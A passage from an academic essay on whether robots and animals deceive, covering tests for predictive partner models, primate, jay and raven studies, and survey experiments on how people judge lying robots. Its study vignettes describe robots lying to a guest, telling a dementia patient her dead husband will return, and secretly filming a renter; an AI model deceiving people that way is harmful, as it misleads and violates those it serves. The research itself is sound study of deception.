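You can try this with two identical copies of the light-following robot. One follows a light to an empty place, and you carry the other there by hand. You then switch off the lamp and let both continue from the same position. Neither has touched food recently, so all their inputs are the same and they will do the same thing. If the robots instead have the rule with a stored result, the one that followed the light will be less likely to follow the next light.

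A difference between the copies could just be an aftereffect of seeing the light. If the blue inputs faded slowly, as the food input does, the copy that had followed the light would act differently for a few seconds without having predicted anything. So the test must also include a pair of copies that end up at food. If the robot makes predictions about lights, following one should affect its later behavior differently when it led to food than when it didn't.

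Even this could come from a fixed rule, such as "if you saw blue in the last ten seconds and there is no food, avoid lights for a minute." The robot's fading trace of blue is a memory of the light, but it also serves as a prediction of food, since the robot uses it only when checking for food. It seems fair to call this a very simple expectation, though the robot could never come to expect anything else from a light. A robot with so little stored state would still be nearly reactive, so the line between agents that can and can't expect something may fall among the simplest machines, which are much simpler than any that plan.

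Applied to the machines discussed so far, the test gives these results:

| Machine | Stored prediction | About another agent? | Does failure change what it does next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-following robot | None | No | No |
| Squirrel robot | None | No | No |
| Hiding robot | Which corridor the seeker will search | Yes | No, because it doesn't learn between rounds |
| Corridor robot | The paths of the other robots | Yes | No, it only makes a new prediction from new positions |
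| Robot with a stored result for each rule | Food at the light | No | Yes |
| Weather computer that corrects its forecasts | Tomorrow's weather | No | Yes |

None of these machines passes both parts of the test, although an engineer could easily modify one so that it did. The corridor robot could store its prediction of where each other robot would be in half a second, measure the error, and keep a greater distance from robots it had predicted badly. It would then have an expectation about each of the other robots by the weaker standard, and arguably by Castelfranchi's too, since a collision would interfere with its goal of getting down the corridor.

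The test is harder to apply when you can't open or copy the machine. Mellmann and colleagues suggest comparing how well reactive and predictive models explain an agent's observed behavior, and inferring that the agent predicts if the predictive models do better. This could mislead, because a predictive model would explain the hider that uses a table as well as the one that plans. Butz and colleagues point out a similar problem: agents that run simulations in advance and store the results can look the same as agents that plan on the spot. A more informative test would break a regularity that the agent has relied on, for example by making its partner suddenly turn the other way, and check whether the agent treats that partner differently the next time they meet.

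## Animals that mislead: fixed rules or mind-reading

Researchers can't read a jay's rules as they can a robot's thirty weights, or start two identical jays from the same position. They have to infer from behavior whether an animal models those it misleads, and after more than 40 years they still disagree about whether any nonhuman animal does. Their methods are also useful for studying robots whose controllers can't be inspected.

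### Four levels of deception

In 1986, the psychologist Robert Mitchell divided animal deception into four levels according to what produces it:

| Level | What produces the deception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The animal's appearance, which it can't control | A butterfly with markings that look like a head at the wrong end |
| 2 | A programmed response to another animal | A lizard that plays dead in front of a predator |
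| 3 | Learning by trial and error | An animal that fakes an injury because this has gained it attention |
| 4 | Recognition of what the other animal believes | A chimpanzee that misleads others so that they won't find food |

Level 4 is the first level that requires a partner model, and that model has to include beliefs, so level 4 requires a theory of mind. An animal at level 3 may have learned to predict what others do, or it may have learned only which acts succeed. The scale has no separate level for a deceiver that predicts where its victim will go without attributing beliefs to the victim.

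The squirrel robot is at level 2, because it visits empty places when it detects a competitor. The light-emitting robots are harder to classify, because their lights are a programmed behavior but their controllers don't detect a rival whose lamp is off.

It is often hard to tell which level an animal has reached, because both explanations can predict the same behavior. Yeroen, the chimpanzee who limped only when Nikkie was around, may have wanted Nikkie to believe that he was still hurt, or he may have noticed that Nikkie left him alone when he limped.

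### Reports from the field

The primatologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne introduced the term "tactical deception" for flexible tricks like one they saw among baboons. A baboon fleeing from another suddenly stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator or a neighboring group. Nothing was there, but the pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

By their definition, an animal deceives when it occasionally uses a normally honest act in a different context, where another animal familiar with the deceiver is likely to misinterpret the act, to the deceiver's advantage. The deceiver doesn't have to intend anything, so a learned habit could qualify.

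Any one researcher rarely sees such events and may be reluctant to publish a few anecdotes, so Whiten and Byrne (1988) pooled them in *Tactical deception in primates*. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, asking for records that matched their definition and examples, and kept all 75 records submitted, including some they thought dubious.

Hans Kummer once watched a female hamadryas baboon take 20 minutes to shift about two meters, still sitting, to a place behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, and the group's leader often didn't tolerate such grooming. From his resting place, the leader could see her tail, back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male.

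Whiten and Byrne ask whether such an animal follows a rule about itself or about its target. The rule "move until I can't see him" is about the animal itself, and it doesn't fit the female, whose head was partly in view. They conclude that she adjusted her posture to what the leader could see. They are more cautious about Dandy, a chimpanzee who covered his erection with his hands when an older male came around the corner, because the rule "put hand in front of penis" would explain his behavior just as well.

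Kummer's report is suggestive, but it can't rule out learning. The female may have groomed young males in many places and found that the leader interrupted her less often when she sat behind something. Nobody knew her history or could repeat the event with the rock moved or the leader absent. The report also doesn't record how often she had settled behind a rock when she had nothing to hide. Kummer's only reason for doubting that the arrangement was accidental was that she moved so slowly.

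Observers also tend to include their interpretation in the description. In another record, females "pretend" to be interested in grooming a mother when they really want to touch her infant. A description without the interpretation would be that they groom the mother and then touch the infant.

More records don't solve this problem. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* draws on a larger catalogue and adjusts for how much researchers have studied each group of primates. It found that tactical deception was disproportionately common in baboons and especially chimpanzees, and that records implying that an animal attributed intentions to others came mainly from great apes. But Whiten and Byrne had already wondered whether chimpanzees attract scientists keen to find cleverness, and counting records would not correct for such a bias.

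Better recording also doesn't settle whether an animal is following a fixed rule or reading another's mind. In *Catch me if you can*, d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024) filmed wild mice in boxes with a single entrance. In 21 of 143 encounters involving black-striped mice, a mouse hid beside the entrance as another came in, and in the clearest cases it slipped out behind the newcomer's back. Five raters agreed almost perfectly about which encounters counted. The researchers argue that this is intentional deception, but the raters agreed only about what the mice did, and a rule such as "freeze beside the entrance, then run when the way is clear" would produce much the same behaviour.

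Systematic observation can at least distinguish between some rules. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, found that macaques hide their mating using distance rather than visibility. A monkey can do this by following a rule about how far away its rivals are, without considering what they can see.

### The logical problem

Experiments let researchers control what an animal has learned, but the first ones had a similar problem. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, describes a 1979 study by Guy Woodruff and David Premack in which chimpanzees saw where a person hid food out of their reach. A trainer in green shared any food he found, while a trainer in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to point to the container with food for the trainer in green and to the empty one for the trainer in white. They misled the trainer in white,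 but a learned rule to point to the empty container when the trainer wears white is enough to explain this.

In 1990, Daniel Povinelli and colleagues added a transfer test to check whether chimpanzees would apply what they had learned to a new situation. Two chimpanzees had learned to trust a trainer who was in the room when someone hid the food, rather than one who came in later. In the transfer test, both trainers were present, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the advice of the trainer without a bag, but they chose at chance in the first five, so they had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test.

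Povinelli, with Jennifer Vonk and later Derek Penn, argued that the difficulty is more general. Suppose that a low-ranking chimpanzee leaves food alone after seeing a dominant one face it. A mind-reader would get there in two steps:

dominant faced the food → dominant knows where it is → dominant will take it

A behavior-reader needs only one:

dominant faced the food → dominant will take it

Since nobody can observe knowledge directly, the mind-reader has to infer it from something observable, such as posture or gaze, and a behavior-reader can respond to the same cue. Both animals then avoid the food in exactly the same trials, so running more trials can't distinguish them. Because of this "logical problem", experiments of this kind can't show that animals read minds, though animals may still be able to.

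Morgan's canon favors treating an animal as a behavior-reader, but Whiten and Byrne argue that mind-reading can be the simpler explanation. If an animal adjusts to many different eye, head and body movements whose only common factor is where another animal's attention is, then representing attention is simpler than storing a rule for each movement.

The goggles test is one proposed way to tell mind-reading from fixed rules. Karg (2015) traces it to a 1998 suggestion by Cecilia Heyes, which Povinelli and Vonk refined. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles of different colors and finds it can see through only one. It then meets others wearing them. It has never watched anyone act in these goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about how wearers behave. If it treats those in the opaque pair as unable to see, it must be drawing on its own experience.

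Andrews objects in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that Povinelli and Vonk's version of the test fails by their own standard. A chimpanzee might have learned that it can't get food while wearing the red goggles, and apply this to others without any idea of seeing. Andrews would rather give animals a chance to look for explanations when someone behaves strangely. Even if the objection succeeds, the goggles test excludes many more rules than the earlier experiments did, because the animal has to apply something it learned about itself to another individual.

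### Virtual jays without theory of mind

Western scrub jays bury food and steal each other's. In experiments by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, jays hid worms in ice-cube trays, sometimes while another jay watched from the next cage. Hours later, they got the trays back when no other jay could see them. They moved a larger proportion of the worms to new places if another jay had watched earlier, as though they had reasoned that the watcher knew where the food was.

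van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, simulated a "virtual bird" that does the same. It remembers only where it has hidden food, where it has found food, and where it has searched in vain. It avoids hiding food near onlookers, which is the only rule that the researchers assume real jays learned beforehand. The rest follows from stress:

1. An onlooker stresses the bird, so it keeps digging up worms that it has just hidden and hiding them again.
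2. Each move leaves a memory of hiding a worm in a place that is now empty.
3. Hours later, the bird is alone and searches many of these empty places.
4. The failures stress it, so it moves worms that it does find.

For the last step, the program calculates a risk for each tray,

S = A_u / (A_u + A_s),

where A_u is the total strength of the bird's memories of failed searches in the tray and A_s is the same for successful ones. The bird moves a worm if S is above 0.6. If all memories were equally strong, five failures in ten searches would give 0.5, and the bird would leave the worm alone. Seven failures would give 0.7, and it would move the worm.

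In one simulation, seven virtual birds, as many as in the real experiment, moved significantly more worms after hiding them in front of an onlooker than after hiding them alone (p = 0.03). When they got back one tray they had filled in company and one they had filled alone, they again moved significantly more worms from the first (p = 0.02). A second simulation, with nine birds, reproduced two subtler findings. The birds moved more worms if the onlooker had been dominant, and proportionally more from the tray that had been nearer the onlooker. They had put few worms in that tray, so more of their searches there failed.

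Van der Vaart and colleagues built in some of this match by making dominant onlookers more stressful than subordinate ones and tuning the birds' avoidance of the near tray to fit the real data. But they didn't program the birds to move worms hours later because of who had been watching, and the birds had no memory of who had. They conclude only that these results don't require mind-reading. They acknowledge that real jays do seem to remember which bird saw which cache, and suggest that seeing the onlooker again might revive the stress the jay felt at the time.

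The model also predicts that any source of stress should make jays hide more food. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this with eight jays. The birds hid an average of 13.7 peanuts, and the researchers secretly removed them all. When the jays got the emptied tray back, along with 40 new peanuts, they hid about as many as when they got back a tray they had never been able to fill (p = 0.73). They did avoid the robbed tray, so they seem to have noticed the loss.

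Their other experiment is a bigger problem for the model. The jays hid marked peanut halves in the same tray twice, once in front of another jay and once alone. Later they retrieved a higher proportion of the halves they had hidden in company than of those they had hidden alone, which replicates the original effect. The virtual bird calculates one risk for the whole tray, so it would not favor these halves. The evidence is modest, since the p-value of 0.031 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. If the effect is real, jays keep some record of which food they hid in company, but that record could be a memory of stress attached to each hiding place rather than a thought about what the other jay knows.

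In the same experiment, the jays didn't hide significantly more halves in front of the onlooker than alone, although Thom and Clayton think the model predicts they would. The researchers acknowledge that they counted only how many halves the jays hid, not how often the jays moved each one, so stress might still have increased re-hiding without increasing the number of halves hidden.

A similar dispute concerns a finding that only jays that had stolen before moved their own food. Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, suggest that former thieves use their own past to predict what an observer will do. According to van der Vaart and colleagues, former thieves may simply have learned that trays can move from cage to cage, which makes a neighbor a threat. *After 150 years of watching* points out that the mind-reading and learned-rule accounts of re-hiding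 both rely on the birds having the same general experience.

### Ravens and the peephole

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, adapted the logic of the goggles test, using two rooms separated by a wall with windows. When the windows were open and a raven in the next room could see in, ravens hid their food faster and went back less often to improve the hiding places. When the windows were covered, they took more time, even though they could still hear the other raven.

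Each cover between the two rooms had a peephole two centimeters wide. The researchers trained ten ravens to look through a peephole, watch a person hide cheese in the next room, and then go in and find it. One raven was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. In the test, the researchers closed the covers, with one peephole open, and used a hidden loudspeaker to play raven calls and wingbeats from the next room, which was empty. The ravens had no gaze to respond to and had never seen another raven use a peephole.

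With the peephole open, the ravens hid their food faster than when everything was closed (p = 0.012) and returned less often to improve their hiding places (p = 0.024). The test statistic for speed is possible only if all nine birds were faster. Neither measure differed significantly from the open-window trials, but for speed this depends on the correction for three comparisons. Without it, the p-value would fall from 0.08 to about 0.03. The results are therefore stronger evidence that an open peephole changed the ravens' behavior than that the ravens treated it like an open window.

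On average, the ravens hid 1.78 items where someone at the peephole could have seen them and 2.78 where nobody could, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.297). A raven that knew what a competitor could see should have preferred to hide items out of view.

This is one of Emery and Clayton's main criticisms. They also object that hiding food quickly isn't a typical way of protecting it, and that the ravens may have been able to see through the peephole that nobody was there. The birds might have been reacting to a strange situation, such as the sounds of an unseen bird. Bugnyar and colleagues had anticipated part of this. The ravens still went back to look at their caches but avoided touching them, which doesn't seem like general caution.

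But the experiment lacked a control in which the recordings were played with both peepholes closed. The sounds came from a live raven when everything was closed and from a loudspeaker in the peephole trials, so this control would have shown whether the hole or the recording made the difference. During training, a person stood behind the open peephole and called the raven by name, so the ravens might also have learned that an open peephole means somebody is there and paying attention to them.

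Bugnyar and colleagues base their interpretation on Whiten's idea of an intervening variable, an internal state that connects many cues to many responses. Suppose four cues can warn a raven of an observer, and three habits protect its food. Separate rules linking each cue to each habit would require 4 × 3 = 12 links. If every cue leads to one internal state, which then controls every habit, 4 + 3 = 7 links are enough. A raven that learns a fifth cue, such as an open peephole, needs only one new link to get all three habits. In the experiment, the open peephole changed two habits at once, as we would expect if both depend on one internal state.

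However, such a state could represent "my food is at risk" instead of "someone can see this." Stress in the jay model also has several causes. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that the stress model predicts more hiding and more return visits, while their ravens made fewer visits to improve caches. This counts against that model, but a raven could have some other state of caution. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* mentions the possibility that an animal might work out what it would do in another's place without assuming anything about the other's mind. It would still be predicting another agent from its own experience, so it would have a partner model without a theory of mind.

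Other species may fail tests of this kind. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer* found no evidence that dogs use their own experience of a barrier to infer what someone else can see.

### Transfer tests and open controllers

The chimpanzees would have misled the trainer in white equally well with or without a model of what he believed. The same is true of the two hiding robots, one of which planned its false trails while the other looked them up in a table. Success at misleading is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a model of its partner, and a transfer test is more informative.

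However, a new situation tests for mind-reading only if its physical similarity to familiar ones would not produce the same behaviour. A robot that has learned to avoid blue lamps will probably avoid slightly greener ones too, because its sensors give similar readings. In the raven experiment, a closed cover with a small hole in it looked much more like a closed window than an open one. The ravens hurried, whereas physical similarity would have led them to take their time.

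One could test a robot in the same way. Suppose it has learned to hide parcels from a rival whenever the rival's camera points at it. The tester lets the robot drive behind a gray screen, which its own camera can see through, and a black one, which blocks its view. The rival then parks behind each screen in turn. If, on the first trial, the robot hides its parcels only when the rival is behind the gray screen, a rule about where the camera points won't explain its behavior. The tester can also search the robot's training records for earlier encounters with such screens, which Kummer couldn't do for a baboon.

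Failing the test is weaker evidence, because an agent with a partner model can also fail. The planning robot has such a model but would keep leaving false tracks for seekers that had stopped trusting them. Passing isn't conclusive either, because a programmer might have added a rule about gray screens, but one can inspect a robot's controller for such a rule. The virtual jay's program is public, and its memory has no entry for other birds. Anyone can remove the stress that onlookers cause and check whether the bird still moves more worms afterward. For real jays, stress remains a hypothesis that researchers have to test indirectly.

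Researchers still disagree about whether a jay represents what a thief knows. When a robot has a small controller, they can find out whether it represents what another agent knows by inspecting the controller. The only remaining dispute is over what the word "deceive" means.

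## How people judge robots that mislead

Researchers have asked people whether robots lie or deceive, because a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it. Their experiments also help test the claim that observers project deception onto machines. If observers merely projected deceit onto whatever looked deceitful, their judgments shouldn't depend on whether anyone was misled.

### A robot at the reception desk

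In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) told people a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want visitors. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but tells the guest she isn't in the hotel.

Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In two of the four versions, Mary was in her office. In the other two she had just left to run errands, so Ken's statement was true without his knowing it. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States online and kept 333 after excluding, for example, those who failed a comprehension question. Each read one version and answered yes or no to three questions about Ken. Kneer reports the percentages for lying, and the others follow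 from the coefficients of the published regressions:

| Participants who said that Ken... | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the robot and the human (p = 0.6).

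Kneer concludes that, in this context, people apply the concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans. The responses to the false statement fit this conclusion very well. But for the true statement, 97% thought that the human intended to deceive and only 78% thought that the robot did (p < 0.001). Perhaps a successful falsehood makes the intention to deceive seem obvious, and people are less sure that a robot has that intention when nobody ends up misled.

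The bottom row counts against the idea that observers merely project deceit onto the robot. Ken has the same thoughts and says the same words in both robot versions, but moving Mary out of the building cuts the share of people who think he deceived the guest from 97% to 18%. Participants seem to have considered whether the guest ended up with a false belief, as they should if "deceive" implies success. They judged lying differently, since most thought Ken could lie by saying something true, which Sobel's definition rules out.

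The result doesn't carry over to reactive robots, because Kneer's story tells participants that the robot, Ken, knows Mary's habits and thinks she is in her office. They only had to attribute an intention to deceive, without deciding whether a robot can have such thoughts, and it is hard to see why else Ken would tell the guest the opposite of what he thinks. Someone who argues that reactive robots can't deceive because they lack models of other agents could agree that Ken lied and still deny that the light-emitting robots deceive.

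People also don't attribute intentions to every machine whose behavior looks purposeful. Kneer mentions another study in which participants accepted that an AI system's painting was art but wouldn't say the system had wanted to make a painting.

### A lie, a secret recording and a complaint

A robot can mislead people about the outside world, pretend to have an ability or inner state that it lacks, or hide one that it has. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, calls these external, superficial and hidden state deception. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, wrote one story for each kind and analyzed answers from 498 people, who each read one story:

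- Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her robot assistant when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago, but tells her that he will be home soon.
- A robot cleans a vacation rental, and nothing suggests that it can do anything else. It secretly films a guest called Alex.
- A robot without feelings helps to carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow. Its coworker Anita tells it to stop and asks someone else to help.

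| Story | Called the robot's behavior deceptive | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Said that nobody else deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 93 of 169 | 62.4 | 22.7 | 132 |
| Secret recording | 117 of 161 | 78.3 | −74.6 | 32 |
| Complaint about soreness | 92 of 166 | 60.4 | −39.3 | 123 |

Only 55% of people in Rosero and colleagues' experiment called the robot's lie to Maria deceptive, while nearly everyone in Kneer's experiment thought the robot deceived the guest when its statement was false. One difference is that Rosero and colleagues allowed the answer "not sure," which 38 people chose. Another 38 said the robot's behavior wasn't deceptive, perhaps because the lie was kind. The experiment doesn't show whether people are more lenient toward robots, because no version of the story had a human caregiver telling the same lie.

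On average, participants approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the complaint about soreness, yet they rated the two about equally deceptive, so they weren't simply using "deceptive" to express disapproval.

Participants gave the highest rating to the secret recording, in which the robot says nothing false. This suggests that people ordinarily count some concealment as deception, whereas Artiga and Paternotte's 2024 definition excludes most concealment. The evidence is limited because there was only one story of each kind. People may have been reacting to the invasion of privacy, and a robot that seems to be only a cleaner arguably gives a false impression even if it says nothing false.

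When Rosero and colleagues asked participants how they would justify what the robot did, 46 of the 166 who read about the complaint referred to its programming or to a robot's inability to deceive, compared with 14 of the 169 who read about Maria. The two groups read about different robots in different situations, so it is hard to say why their answers differed. But the answers show that some people consider programming relevant without anyone explaining it to them.

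### Blaming the people behind the robot

Most people who read about the secret recording told Rosero and colleagues that someone other than the robot had also engaged in deception. Of the 161 participants, 111 named the property's owner or manager, who would use the recording, and only 16 named the programmer or creator. These counts don't support the abstract's claim that participants saw this deception as stemming more from the designers than from the robot. Participants named programmers most often in the story about Maria, where 36 of 169 did so.

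Many people who named a human as deceptive also called the robot's behavior deceptive. Of the 161 people who read the recording story, 117 called the robot's behavior deceptive and 129 named someone else as deceptive, so at least 117 + 129 − 161 = 85 did both.

Kneer worries that if people blame robots for lying, they may let off the humans who use robots to spread falsehoods. Rosero and colleagues describe an experiment that gives this some support. Students who received harsh feedback while studying for an exam assigned less blame when they thought it came from a previously programmed AI agent than when they thought it came from a person in another room responding through an avatar. Kneer's own experiment can't test the worry, because participants judged only how much blame Ken deserved and not, for example, whether the hotel or the robot's manufacturer deserved any.

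Both experiments asked participants about someone else being deceived. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 studies in which robots misled the participants themselves. The effects ranged from reduced trust to greater engagement and better performance. The review covers only deliberately programmed behavior, excluding accidental and emergent behavior and robots that deceive only other robots, so it provides little evidence about how people would judge a misleading light that evolved. Esposito and colleagues also adopt Sætra's view that robots are only tools of deception, without testing it.

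### Who is the deceiver?

Sætra compares robots to costumes that their designers wear at a masquerade. On this view, when a robot fools someone, the deceiver is a human behind it, who may be its producer, distributor or owner. This fits how participants judged the owner of the vacation rental, but it doesn't fit their willingness to also call the robot's behavior deceptive.

Sætra's argument also has a gap, because a human could be responsible for every robot deception even if robots do the deceiving. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay when it bites a neighbor, but the dog still did the biting. Sætra closes the gap by assuming that robots can't own their actions. Without this assumption, the light-emitting robot would be a deceiver whether or not anyone intended the result, because Sætra defines deception broadly as any action that misleads someone.

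Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person who has the false belief and argue that deception can happen without anyone intending it. The makers of Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, didn't want anyone to think it was a real seal. But if its appearance and behavior lead someone to believe it has feelings, Sharkey and Sharkey say that person has been deceived. They give the example of people with dementia who come to believe a toy doll is a real baby and try to feed it.

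The doll example makes Sharkey and Sharkey's account of deception broader than a functional one. Nobody designed the doll to pass for a real baby, so the false belief seems to be a side effect. If that is enough for deception, a white wall that looks red under a red lamp is deceptive too. Their examples of animal mimicry and camouflage support a narrower conclusion, because selection favored the misleading appearance in those cases.

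By Danaher's definition, a robot deceives if it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations that normally go with it, and if doing so serves an ulterior end, either the robot's or someone else's. The robot doesn't need a model of its victim. Danaher thinks that even the simplest algorithm can have a goal, in the sense of an output it aims to produce, but that it is more important to ask whose goals a robot's signals really serve.

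Danaher denies that a robot's outward signs of feeling are usually deceptive. We can't observe other people's feelings directly, so we infer them from behavior, and Danaher argues that we should judge robots the same way. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares about you, its lack of a biological brain is no reason to call the signs false. The signs become deceptive if they conflict with the rest of its behavior. This is a claim about what evidence justifies our beliefs about feelings, not about what feelings are.

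More than half of the participants who read about a robot that appeared sore called its behavior deceptive. This result doesn't refute Danaher's view, because the story told participants that the robot couldn't have feelings, whereas Danaher thinks we normally have to infer from behavior whether a robot has feelings. Sætra objects more directly, arguing that a robot faking pain also hides its inability to feel it. If hidden deception is a betrayal, as Danaher says, then superficial deception can't be harmless.

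Danaher's approach is also less convincing for very simple machines. Behavior may be the best evidence we have about a system whose workings nobody can interpret. But if someone built Braitenberg's timid vehicle, you could see that two sensors and two wires explain why it flees from lamps, and you would have good reason to stop calling it afraid. Danaher could reply that fleeing from lamps is too small a part of what frightened animals do to be convincing evidence of fear.

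### Judging a character

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, propose that people treat a social robot much as they treat a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People see a machine, take it to depict a character, and play along with the character. They also recognize that designers, makers and owners are responsible for the robot. On this account, someone can say without contradiction that both the character and the owner of the house deceived Alex, because the first judgment is about the depicted scene and the second is about the real one.

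In *On depicting social agents*, a reply to critics, Clark and Fischer (2023) apply this idea to studies that ask people to rate robots' minds. One study described the robot Kismet by name, called it "he" and mentioned its facial expressions. Clark and Fischer think people rated the character and would have answered differently about Kismet's machinery. The same could be true of Ken, who has a name and a job in the story. Clark and Fischer add that many answers about machines' minds are metaphors. People may say that a pillow programmed to hug them has "a mind of its own," but would deny that it literally has one.

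Kneer cites some evidence against extending this to all such answers. When researchers let participants say that an AI system had only "knowledge" in scare quotes, most said it had knowledge in the literal sense instead. However, someone who literally attributes knowledge to a machine might still use "deceive" metaphorically, and Kneer didn't offer participants a metaphorical answer about Ken.

The evolved robots don't fit Clark and Fischer's account well, because interpreting a depiction involves working out what its creator meant it to show. Nobody meant the robots with blue lights to depict liars, although some journalists called them liars.

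### What a majority can settle

These experiments can show how people use "lie" and "deceive" and whom they blame, but not what is inside a robot. Even if 92% of people say that a robot lied, their answers are not evidence that its controller has a model of its partner.

Majority opinion also can't settle which definition of deception is best for science. Many people call spiders insects, but biologists have good reasons not to. Ordinary usage matters more to Artiga and Paternotte than to Birch, so even a clear result about usage would be stronger evidence against some definitions than others.

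The most useful result would come from people who understand how a reactive robot works. Kneer and Rosero and colleagues didn't explain any robot's rules to participants. An experimenter could show people a robot that lights up away from food while its rivals drive toward the light. Everyone would learn how the controller works, but the explanation would come in four versions:

| | The light persists because it draws rivals away | The light comes from a short circuit |
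|---|---|---|
| The robot predicts where its rivals will go | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| The robot has no information about what its rivals will do | Version 3 | Version 4 |

If people think deceiving requires a model of the victim, far fewer should call the robot a deceiver in version 3 than in version 1. If they think the signal's history matters more, versions 1 and 3 should get similar answers, and fewer people should call the robot a deceiver in versions 2 and 4. A fifth group could watch the robot without any explanation, to show how much knowing the rules changes people's judgments.

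The answer choices should include "it deceives them, but only in a manner of speaking," so that participants who mean "deceives" as a metaphor can say so. The experimenter should ask separately whether the robot expected its rivals to come to the light.
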